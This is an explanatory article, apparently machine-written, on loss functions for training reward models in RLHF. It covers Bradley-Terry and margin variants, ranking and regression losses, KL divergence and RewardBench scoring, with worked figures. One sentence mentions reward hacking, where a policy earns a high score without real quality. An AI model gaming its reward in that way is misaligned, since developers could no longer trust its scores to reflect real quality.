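# Choosing the training loss for reward models: ranking, regression and divergence objectives

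## What a reward model is and how it is judged

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the score, which should be higher for better answers. Developers of language models need one when no program can measure quality directly, for example when judging whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human judgements of answers and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. In this last step the language model is called the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever selects the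 actions.

Training the reward model requires a loss, a formula that measures how badly the scores fit the human judgements. Some losses train the model only to score the better of two answers higher. Others train it to predict a number that people gave, or how their opinions were spread across several options.

### From text to a score

Developers usually build a reward model out of an existing language model. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes for each token a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which encodes the text up to that point. Its last layer normally converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. For a reward model the developer swaps that layer for a much smaller one, a linear head:

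r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state of the last token, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The head uses the last token's hidden state because a language model processes text from left to right, so only that state draws on the whole answer. The result r is a single number with no natural unit or range.

The head can also have several outputs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained some reward models with one output and others with five, one for each quality that human annotators had rated. A developer can learn more about an answer from five outputs, but has to decide how to combine them before using the model to judge which of two answers is better.

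Reward models learn from ratings, preference pairs and preference strengths, and the same work collected all three for the same answers. Each annotator saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then picked the better answer, which produced a preference pair of one chosen and one rejected answer, and rated the strength of that preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Annotators could not declare a tie, but they could discard both answers as invalid.

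Ratings and preferences are closely related but not interchangeable. In this dataset, the strength and direction of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Yet in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response, so a comparison can capture differences too fine for a five-point scale. But the network can't learn from a preference label which prompt got better answers, because two excellent answers can get the same label as two dreadful ones.

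People also agreed only moderately in their raw preference labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Wang and colleagues therefore dropped the tasks with the widest spread of opinion and those whose average preference rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models this way on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual recall and other skills. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 candidates for each prompt, and the candidate that each reward model scored highest counted as the response.

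Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes answers that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so. This repeats over many batches of prompts. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

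where x is the prompt, y the answer, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the price of moving. Malik and colleagues ran 17 reward models through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm of this type, mostly with β at 0.05.

### Ranking accuracy

Running either procedure for every candidate reward model takes a lot of resources, so researchers mostly judge reward models by ranking accuracy, which is the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. A pair counts as correct when the score gap d, the chosen score minus the rejected score, is above zero, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

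Accuracy depends only on whether each chosen answer scores higher than the rejected answer to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives the chosen and rejected answers scores of 3.1 and 3.0 for one prompt, and −2.0 and −7.0 for another. Both chosen answers score higher than their rejected counterparts, so accuracy is 100%. Accuracy doesn't compare answers across prompts, so it doesn't matter that the first prompt's rejected answer outscores the second prompt's chosen answer. Adding 100 to both scores for the second prompt leaves accuracy unchanged, as does shrinking the gap between them from 5.0 to 0.1. But lowering the first chosen answer's score from 3.1 to 2.9 puts it below the rejected answer's 3.0, and accuracy drops to 50%.

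A metric that checks only the order of scores is enough for best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring answer to a single prompt. Reinforcement learning is also unaffected by a constant added to every score for a prompt, because the constant raises the average reward by the same amount whatever the policy does. But it is affected by the size of the gaps between scores, since a gap of 5.0 counts for much more against the penalty term than a gap of 0.1. Score distributions vary a good deal between reward models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) plotted the scores of several models on the same test, and few had a bell-shaped distribution and fewer still were centred on zero.

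Noise in the test labels limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. Lambert and colleagues put the limit at 60 to 70% for the older preference datasets because the annotators disagreed so often. A perfect reward model and a decent one therefore get similar scores on these datasets.

### Training, and three things people call convergence

Training lowers the loss by small steps. At each step a program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, a list of slopes, one per weight in the network, which shows how the loss would respond if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the downhill direction:

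θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. (Optimisers in practice rescale the gradient first.) If the learning rate is too high the loss jumps about or blows up; if it is too low, training ends before the model has learned much. Wang and colleagues used between 0.000001 and 0.000003 for their reward models, which they built on a 70-billion-parameter language model.

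Lambert says that reward models are most commonly trained for a single epoch, or one pass through the training data, to avoid overfitting, which means fitting quirks of the training pairs that do not recur elsewhere. However, eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained used two epochs. Training can be short in either case. The training part of the HelpSteer2-Preference data has 6,766 pairs, so one epoch takes about 106 steps with batches of 64 pairs.

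Convergence loosely means that further training steps change little. People who train reward models use the word for at least three observations: the loss has fallen and flattened out, ranking accuracy on held-out pairs (pairs kept out of training) has levelled off, or a given answer gets nearly the same score from one saved version of the model to the next.

The loss, the accuracy and the scores can level off at different times. For example, if a pair is already in the right order with a gap of d = 2, and training widens the gap to 4, the standard ranking loss, −log σ(d) with σ the logistic function, falls from 0.127 to 0.018. Accuracy stays the same, though the scores are still changing. The loss on held-out pairs can even rise while accuracy holds steady, if the model grows more confident about the few pairs it gets wrong. A pair with a gap of −4 has a loss of about 4.02, as much as about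 220 correct pairs with a gap of 4 combined. So when someone reports that one loss converges faster than another, readers need to know which quantity was measured. Raw loss values are of little help in comparing different formulas, since a squared error and a logarithm of a probability are not in the same units.

### RewardBench and its successor

The RewardBench test made ranking accuracies comparable between laboratories. Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and partner universities released it in 2024. It has 2,985 tasks, each a prompt with one chosen and one rejected answer. To avoid the accuracy ceiling of older datasets, they favoured pairs in which the rejected answer is worse for a reason one can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact.

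| Category | Tasks | Typical contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough answer against a clearly weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A correct answer against a polished one that misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refusing a dangerous request; answering a harmless one that contains alarming words |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a faulty version |

Wang and colleagues and most later work report the overall score as the plain mean of the four category accuracies, with mathematics and code counting equally inside Reasoning. Some early figures use the original formula, which included a fifth category, Prior Sets, made up of older preference datasets. This category counted at half weight because, according to the RewardBench leaderboard, developers could train on the matching training data. In *Separate Scores*, a request posted to the leaderboard's maintainers,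 Haoxiang-Wang objected that models without a Prior Sets result gained an unfair advantage. The request cited the reward model ArmoRM, whose score would rise to 90.8 without that category. Lambert and colleagues list the same model at 89.0. Because the choice of formula can change a model's score by nearly two points, it is worth checking before comparing figures from different papers.

Small differences in overall score also call for caution. Because the categories count equally but differ in size, one Chat Hard task moves the overall score by about 0.055 points and one coding task by about 0.013. A half-point difference could therefore come from nine Chat Hard tasks or about forty coding tasks. If we treat the tasks as random draws from a larger pool, an overall score near 93 has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. Two models tested on the same tasks share some of this sampling error,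 so the difference between them may be more reliable than that figure suggests, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is still weak evidence that one model is better.

Scores on RewardBench now leave little room for improvement. The best open model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0, and by 1 October 2024 Wang and colleagues had reached 94.1. Stanford AIMS's *RewardBench* entry, part of a collection of test results, classes the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models well.

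RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues built at Ai2 with partners, is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations that no earlier test had used. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct answer highest, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The final score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores.

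The ties domain contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every valid answer above every invalid one and if the gap between valid and invalid answers is larger than the spread among the valid ones. This is the only part of either benchmark where the size of the gaps matters. Adding a constant to every score still makes no difference.

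Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for instance, scored 93.8 on the first and 75.8 on the second. The highest RewardBench 2 score Malik and colleagues report is 84.1, from a model that scored only 66.3 on precise instruction following. They also found that results on the two tests agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models towards the first test. Researchers still use both tests. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on each but leaves out the ties domain, so its RewardBench 2 averages are not directly comparable with the official ones.

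RewardBench 2 is a good guide to best-of-n selection. Across the 113 reward models, its score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked out of 16. The correlation with results after reinforcement learning is much weaker, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation for the top models on the original RewardBench.

Neither leaderboard shows why one reward model beats another. Malik and colleagues trained all their own models with the same loss, and the scores still varied widely with other choices, such as the training data and the starting model. Combining two preference datasets beat using either one alone for every starting model they tried. In mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed others built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. A released reward model with an unusual loss may therefore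 rank highly because of its data or the language model it was built on. Comparing losses that use pairs with losses that use ratings is even harder, because each needs its own kind of label, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier public dataset that properly supplied both for the same answers. Isolating the effect of the loss requires measuring how much it changes the course of training and the final accuracy while the prompts, answers and human judgements stay fixed.

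## Pairwise ranking losses

A ranking loss depends only on the score gap d, so annotators only need to say which of two answers they preferred. The standard version, the Bradley-Terry loss, comes from a probability model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Papers on reward models usually credit the loss to Ouyang and colleagues, who used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Most other ranking losses change one part of the same formula, either to account for how strongly people preferred an answer or to change the relative weight of easy and hard pairs.

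### The Bradley-Terry loss

Bradley and Terry's model gives every item a hidden strength p, which must be positive, and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons out of four. Scores can be negative, so Lambert writes the strength of an answer as exp(r), where r is its score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the chosen answer's strength leaves a formula that contains only the gap:

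P(chosen beats rejected) = exp(r_c) / (exp(r_c) + exp(r_r)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = σ(d)

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the annotator picks the chosen answer, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training then follows the principle of maximum likelihood, which is to look for the network weights that make the observed choices most probable. If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of σ(d) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising, which gives the loss for one pair:

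L = −log σ(d) = log(1 + exp(−d))

Both forms appear in the literature and are equal. Lambert points out that the logarithm has to come before the averaging, because maximising the average probability is a different goal. With the logarithm, a single pair that the model gives a probability of 0.01 adds as much to the loss as about 44 pairs at 0.9.

The slope of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). The quantity 1 − σ(d) is the gradient weight, which sets how hard a training step pushes the two scores apart. It equals the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make. A tie has a weight of 0.5, a badly misranked pair has a weight close to 1, and a pair with a wide gap in the right direction has a weight close to 0. For a reward model with a linear head, one step on one pair changes the head's weights as follows, where h_c and h_r are the hidden states of the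 chosen and rejected answers:

w ← w + η (1 − σ(d)) (h_c − h_r)

The constant b adds the same amount to both scores and drops out, so the loss does not fix the zero point of the scale. The best reward model that Wang and colleagues trained gave the RewardBench answers scores between −33.5 and 2.7, and an answer with a score of −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected.

The loss does not firmly fix the width of the scale either. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for the case where only the linear head is trained and some choice of its weights orders every training pair correctly. Scaling up those weights widens every gap, so the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. Disagreement in the data stops this growth. If three out of four annotators prefer answer A to answer B and all four labels go into the training set, the loss is lowest when the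 gap d satisfies σ(d) = 0.75, which gives d = log 3, or about 1.10. But preference datasets often hold one merged label per pair, as HelpSteer2-Preference does, and then only conflicts between similar pairs and the end of training limit the growth.

The model assumes that every answer has one strength, that all annotators perceive it with the same amount of noise, and that there are no ties. It also assumes that differences in strength add. If A is stronger than B by 1 and B is stronger than C by 1, then A must be stronger than C by 2 and beat it 88% of the time. Preferences need not follow this pattern in a group where some people value brevity and others value detail.

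### Losses that aim at a fixed gap

While building the Skywork reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, compared eight losses on the same training data, and none of the alternatives consistently beat the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Two of them set a target for the gap, the margin m. The hinge loss, familiar from an older type of classifier called the support vector machine, charges for any shortfall and nothing else:

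L = max(0, m − d)

Margin squared error charges for distance from the target in either direction:

L = (d − m)²

Suppose the target margin is m = 1 and the current score gap is d = 0.5, so the pair is in the right order but the gap is too small. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.474, the hinge loss is 0.5 and the margin squared error is 0.25. All three push the scores further apart, with a gradient weight of 0.378 for Bradley-Terry and 1 for the other two.

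At d = 3, the three losses no longer all widen the gap. The Bradley-Terry loss has fallen to 0.049 and its weight to 0.047, so it still widens the gap slightly. The hinge loss is 0 and has no effect on the pair. Margin squared error has risen to 4, and its gradient weight, 2(m − d), is −4. The negative sign means that a training step lowers the chosen score and raises the rejected one, which narrows the gap even though the model already ranks the pair correctly and confidently.

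Margin squared error assumes that every preferred answer is better by the same amount, so whether it is sensible depends on what the annotator meant. Wang and colleagues' annotators could choose "slightly better" for a difference in taste and were to choose "much better" when one answer was correct and the other wrong, but a fixed target sets the same score gap for both cases. The hinge loss assumes only that the preferred answer is better by at least m. In either loss, m mainly sets the unit of the scale, because doubling both m and every score multiplies the loss by a constant and leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

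Margin squared error is a ranking loss in the form of a regression loss, with d as the prediction and m as the target, but it doesn't measure how good either answer is on its own. Liu and colleagues also tried a cross-entropy loss, −log σ(r_c) − log(1 − σ(r_r)), which separately pushes chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below zero. Adding 100 to both scores changes its value, so it isn't a ranking loss in the strict sense. It also gives a decent answer that lost to an excellent one the same target as a terrible answer.

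### Using the strength of preference

Many annotators record how much better the preferred answer is, and the plain Bradley-Terry loss throws that information away. Meta put it back in *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its language models of that name, by subtracting a margin inside the logistic function:

L = −log σ(d − m)

Meta's annotators graded each preference on four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The developers set a larger m for stronger grades so that the reward model would learn to score those answers further apart. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives one of Meta's sets of m values as 3, 2, 1 and 0.

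This loss is a smoothed version of the hinge loss. Its gradient weight is 1 − σ(d − m), which is close to 1 when the gap d is well below the margin m and falls towards 0 as d rises above it. At d = m the weight is still 0.5, the same as the plain loss gives a tie, so training continues to widen the gap past the margin. With m = 1, the loss is 0.974 at d = 0.5 and 0.127 at d = 3.

Meta's test results support the idea that the grades are informative. Its helpfulness reward model correctly ranked 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in the helpfulness test set but only 54.7% of those in the lowest grade, barely more than chance. People also agreed with each other more often about pairs whose responses differed more clearly.

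Other developers set margins without asking annotators for a grade. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), the margin is the absolute difference between the ratings of the two answers, so ratings of 5 and 2 would give a margin of 3. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes a margin based on a calculated preference strength, and *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) presents one based on the reward model's own confidence, as a cheaper substitute for human grades. Because a confidence-based margin adds no new human judgement, it can sharpen distinctions the model already makes but can't correct the model when it is confidently wrong about a type of answer.

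Wang and colleagues moved the strength outside the logarithm. Their scaled Bradley-Terry loss multiplies the plain loss by the strength s, which is 1, 2 or 3:

L = −s · log σ(d)

Multiplying the loss by the preference strength s makes the gradient weight s(1 − σ(d)), where d is the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. This is equivalent to showing the model pairs with a strong preference more often, so a "much better" pair counts as three ordinary ones. Unlike a margin, scaling doesn't set a target for the reward gap.

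To argue for scaling, they calculated both losses for several gaps. If the annotator chose "much better" (strength 3) and the model ranks the responses correctly with a gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They worry that such a high loss on a correct prediction could drive the model away from it. The gradients make this less of a concern than the loss values suggest. The gradient weights are 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss, so both push the model towards a wider gap with nearly the same force.

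The scaled and margin losses differ most on pairs the model ranks wrongly. When the model prefers the wrong answer by a gap of 3, the scaled loss has a weight of 2.86 for a "much better" pair and 0.95 for a "slightly better" one. The margin loss can't have a weight above 1, so it gives the two mistakes almost the same weight. Wang and colleagues expect scaling to be more robust to annotation errors because people make more errors on slight preferences, which scaling weights less than strong ones. The argument is plausible and fits Meta's figures by grade, but it depends on strong labels being reliable, since a wrong "much better" label has three times the weight of a wrong "slightly better" one.

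### The objection to margins and scaling

Afsharrad and colleagues criticise both methods as heuristics. The Bradley-Terry loss follows from an explicit model of how a person picks the better answer, but neither modification has a model of how a person decides between "slightly better" and "much better". Developers therefore have to choose the margins or multipliers by hand, with no principle for deciding whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one. They also have to tune the numbers again if a new dataset has five grades instead of three.

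In the margin loss, σ(d − m) can't be the probability that the first of two answers wins, because with equal scores and m = 1, each answer would win with a probability of 0.27, leaving 46% of cases without an outcome. The loss also doesn't limit the score gap for weak preferences. A margin of 0 reduces it to the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps widening the gap, so a "negligibly better" pair can end up with a larger gap than a "significantly better" one.

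Scaling is easier to interpret statistically, although the interpretation doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' data. Multiplying the loss by 3 is equivalent to counting three independent votes for the same answer, because the probability of those votes is σ(d)³, and its negative logarithm is 3 times the plain loss. In their data, a strength of 3 is the rounded mean of three annotators' grades, and the annotation guidelines define the grades by kinds of fault, such as a failure to follow instructions. A "slightly better" pair on which all three annotators agreed also has three votes, but scaling counts it once.

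The same criticism covers soft labels, a method that Afsharrad and colleagues trace to a 2024 paper by Gunter and colleagues. Here the developer turns each grade into a probability q and trains on

L = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, so it sets a finite target for the gap d. Typical q values of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 give target gaps of about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. This approach assumes that a grade indicates how many people would agree with the choice, but the probabilities are still guesses.

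Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data with an ordinal likelihood, a probability model for ordered categories. A heuristic may still work well without a theory behind it, though, and margins may matter less as datasets grow. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin for its next generation of models because the improvements diminished with more data.

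### Shifting the emphasis between easy and hard pairs

Temperature, focal weighting and the tempered logarithm change how much each pair counts according to how well the model already ranks it, so they need no grades.

A temperature T divides the gap before the logistic function:

L = −log σ(d / T)

Liu and colleagues used a temperature T to adjust how sharply the predicted probability responds to the score gap. With T = 2, a gap of 3 means an 82% chance instead of 95%. The assumed model of the annotator is unchanged, because a reward model with scores twice as large would make the same predictions as before. Temperature can still affect training, since the gradient weight of a pair with equal scores falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the scores must change more to reach the same predictions. The wider gaps also carry over into later reinforcement learning.

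Focal weighting comes from image recognition, where most training examples are easy and can drown out the rest. It multiplies the loss by the probability of the wrong choice, raised to a power γ:

L = −(1 − σ(d))^γ · log σ(d)

*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward-model loss that multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by (1 − 2·max(σ(d) − 0.5, 0))^γ to avoid overfitting to a large number of easy pairs. The multiplier reduces the loss only when the pair is already in the right order, so misranked pairs keep the full loss.

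Liu and colleagues tested this variant as "focal with penalty". The formula reduces the weight of confident pairs and adds nothing for near-ties, although they describe the penalty as one on near-ties. InternLM2's developers use "penalty" for a separate term, −(log(r + 5) + log(5 − r)), which they add with a weight λ to keep every score r between −5 and 5. This term depends on the scores themselves, so it gives them the fixed range that a ranking loss lacks.

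The tempered logarithm, which Liu and colleagues also tested, replaces the logarithm with a power of the probability:

L = (1 − σ(d)^(1−t)) / (1 − t)

As t approaches 1, this loss becomes the Bradley-Terry loss. At t = 0 it is 1 − σ(d), so training maximises the average probability σ(d), which Lambert distinguishes from maximising likelihood. Liu and colleagues set t below zero, which further reduces the influence of badly misranked pairs.

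The table gives the gradient weight of each loss for a pair in the wrong order (d = −3) and for the two gaps in the earlier example. Every loss with a margin uses a margin of 1. The values s = 3, T = 2, γ = 2 and t = −1 are illustrative, and p stands for σ(d).

| Loss | Gradient weight | d = −3 | d = 0.5 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 − p | 0.953 | 0.378 | 0.047 |
| Margin inside the logistic function | 1 − σ(d − m) | 0.982 | 0.622 | 0.119 |
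| Scaled by strength | s(1 − p) | 2.858 | 1.133 | 0.142 |
| Temperature | (1 − σ(d/T)) / T | 0.409 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| Focal | (1 − p)^γ (1 − p − γp log p) | 1.127 | 0.138 | 0.0003 |
| Tempered log | p^(1−t) (1 − p) | 0.002 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Hinge | 1 below m, 0 above | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin squared error | 2(m − d) | 8 | 1 | −4 |

The d = −3 column shows how strongly each loss responds to a possible label error. Either the model has yet to learn such a pair or the annotator mislabelled it, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, this pair gets about 20 times the weight of a pair with a gap of 3. Under the focal loss it gets about 3,600 times the weight, which is useful if hard pairs contain the most information and harmful if many of them are mislabelled. The tempered logarithm gives the pair almost no weight, which protects the model from wrong labels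 but makes its real mistakes very slow to correct. Margin squared error is the most sensitive to wrong labels, because its weight keeps growing as d becomes more negative.

### Rankings of more than two answers

Annotators sometimes rank several answers to one prompt, and for InstructGPT they ranked 4 to 9. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers give 6 pairs and 9 give 36. Lambert explains that these pairs are highly correlated, and that shuffling them into the dataset as if they were unrelated makes a reward model overfit. Prompts with more answers would also dominate the loss. InstructGPT's developers therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their Bradley-Terry losses.

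The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices instead. The annotator picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage the probability of a pick is the strength of that answer divided by the total strength of all the answers still available. The loss is the negative logarithm of the product:

L = −Σ_k log [ exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + exp(r_k+1) + … + exp(r_K)) ]

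Here r_1 is the score of the top-ranked answer and r_K is the score of the last-ranked answer. When there are only two answers, this loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert gives the Starling models, two early open models trained with RLHF, as examples of the general loss in use.

Suppose an annotator ranks three answers, and the model scores them 2, 1 and 0 in that order. The model gives the first pick a probability of 0.665 and the second pick 0.731, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.486 and a loss of 0.721. The gradient pushes the top score up with a weight of 0.335 and the bottom score down with 0.359. The middle score barely moves (0.024 upwards), because the first pick pushes it down and the second pushes it up by slightly more. The Bradley-Terry losses of the three separate pairs add up to 0.753, but that sum treats the ranking as three independent judgements, when the annotator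 made only two picks.

Plackett-Luce assumes that the odds between two answers stay the same whatever else is on the list. This assumption is doubtful when an annotator sees two near-copies of one answer, because the copies would compete with each other for first place. The loss in this form also needs a complete order. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math, a language model for mathematics, had only six solutions per problem, each marked correct or incorrect, with no order among the correct ones. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) calls their loss listwise, but it is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over every pairing of a correct solution with an incorrect one. Three correct solutions out of six give nine such pairs, and one correct solution gives five.

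## Regression and divergence losses

Regression losses and pointwise cross-entropy compare each answer's score with its own label, so they do not need paired answers. Divergence losses compare predicted probabilities with the distribution of people's judgements.

### Squared error on one rating

The usual regression loss for an answer with score r and rating y is

L = (r − y)²

Its slope is 2(r − y), so the push on the score is proportional to the error and stops when the score equals the rating. If several annotators rated the same answer, the average loss splits into two parts:

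average of (r − y_i)² = (r − mean rating)² + variance of the ratings

The best score is therefore the mean rating, and no reward model can get its loss below the variance of the ratings. For ratings of 2, 4 and 4, the best score is 3.33 and the minimum loss is 0.89. A regression loss that flattens out well above zero may have reached its minimum.

The predicted scores are in the units of the rating scale. A predicted helpfulness of 3.3 should mean much the same for a cooking question as for a coding question, so a developer can, for example, reject every answer that scores below 2. But the loss assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4 and that annotators use the scale in the same way. A strict annotator may give a 3 to an answer that a lenient one would give a 4. Comparisons are less affected by such differences because an annotator's strictness applies to both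 answers in a pair.

Regression still trains the score gap when both answers to a prompt have ratings. If e_c and e_r are the errors (score minus rating) for the chosen and rejected answers, then

e_c² + e_r² = ½(e_c − e_r)² + ½(e_c + e_r)²

The term with e_c − e_r is the error in the gap, and it equals half the margin squared error when the margin is the difference between the two ratings. The term with e_c + e_r is the error in the overall level of the two answers, which has no effect on ranking accuracy. Part of the regression loss therefore trains the network to predict how good the answers to a prompt are in general. That may help the network learn something useful about quality or make it worse at fine distinctions, and we can't tell which from the formula.

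### Several attributes and one reward

When the reward model has one output per attribute, as it can with the HelpSteer2 ratings, the loss adds up the squared errors:

L = Σ_k (r_k − y_k)²

Developers usually combine the outputs into one score with a weighted sum, and the weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose answer A scores 4 for correctness and 1 for verbosity, and answer B scores 3 for both. With a plain mean, B scores higher, 3.0 to 2.5, because verbosity adds as much to the score as correctness. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for verbosity, A scores higher, 3.7 to 3.0.

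Developers can set the weights by hand or learn them. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes how ArmoRM learns to set them with a small gating network. The developers first train the attribute outputs by regression and freeze them, then train the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. In Dorka's version, the gating network takes only the prompt as input, so correctness can count for more in a mathematics question than in a request for a poem. Because this type of model is trained with both regression and ranking losses, its benchmark results can't be credited to either alone.

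Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, expect scoring several attributes to make reward hacking harder, because a policy can't earn a high total through helpfulness alone. A weighted sum gives only partial protection, since a large gain on one attribute can offset a loss on another. They also note that good attribute ratings are scarce, so models trained on them often score answers less well than ranking models trained on large preference datasets. They therefore train a ranking output and attribute outputs on one shared network.

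### Pointwise cross-entropy

Sometimes the label is only good (y = 1) or bad (y = 0). Pointwise cross-entropy turns the score into a probability that the answer is good, and penalises the model when that probability is far from the label:

L = −y log σ(r) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(r))

Binary cross-entropy has gradient σ(r) − y with respect to the score r, where y is the answer's label. A score of 0 means a predicted 50% chance that the answer is good, and a score of 2 means 88%. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, binary cross-entropy fixes the zero point, so an answer's score can be interpreted without comparing it to another answer's. It is better suited to checkable labels, such as whether a program passes its tests, than to preference pairs.

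Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, often use this loss. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained such models on the same step labels with cross-entropy and with squared error. They describe squared error as more sensitive to outliers. This is true for unbounded scores, but when the prediction is a probability, cross-entropy is more sensitive. If the model gives a correct step a probability of 0.01, the squared error is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the cross-entropy is 4.6 and has no upper limit.

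Their results depended on the task. Among their conventional models, which read a solution from left to right, squared error selected correct solutions better than cross-entropy in 16 of 18 combinations of base model, solution writer and test set. Cross-entropy did better on three of the four parts of ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. On the Omni-MATH part, its F1 score was 26.0 out of 100, against 5.4 for squared error. The reversal may be because finding an error requires a threshold between good and bad steps, while selection only requires ranking solutions correctly. The ProcessBench comparison used only one base model.

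### KL divergence to the share of votes

When several people compare the same two answers, the developer can keep the share q who preferred the first one instead of recording only the winner. The model predicts a share p = σ(d), where d is now the first answer's score minus the second's. The KL divergence measures how far the prediction is from the votes:

KL(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

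It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Separating the logarithms gives

KL(q ‖ p) = [−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)] − [−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)]

The first bracket is the cross-entropy between the votes and the prediction. The second is the entropy of the votes, a measure of how divided they were. Therefore

cross-entropy = KL divergence + entropy of the votes

The votes don't depend on the network's weights, so their entropy is constant, and KL divergence and cross-entropy have the same gradient. Only the reported loss value differs. The same derivation works for any number of categories.

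The soft-label loss for graded preferences is this cross-entropy with q guessed rather than counted from votes. The Bradley-Terry loss is the special case q = 1, where the label has no entropy and the KL divergence reduces to −log p = −log σ(d). Moving from Bradley-Terry to a KL loss on vote shares therefore changes the labels but not the formula.

As with soft labels, the loss is lowest where σ(d) = q, so the gap d depends on the label. For a 75% label, the gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The table compares that label with a one-sided one.

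| Gap d | Cross-entropy, 75% label | KL divergence, 75% label | Either loss, 100% label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.131 | 0.693 |
| 1.10 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.236 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 1.502 | 0.940 | 0.002 |

With the 75% label, both losses rise again once the gap exceeds 1.10, and they always differ by 0.562, the entropy of the votes. With the 100% label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

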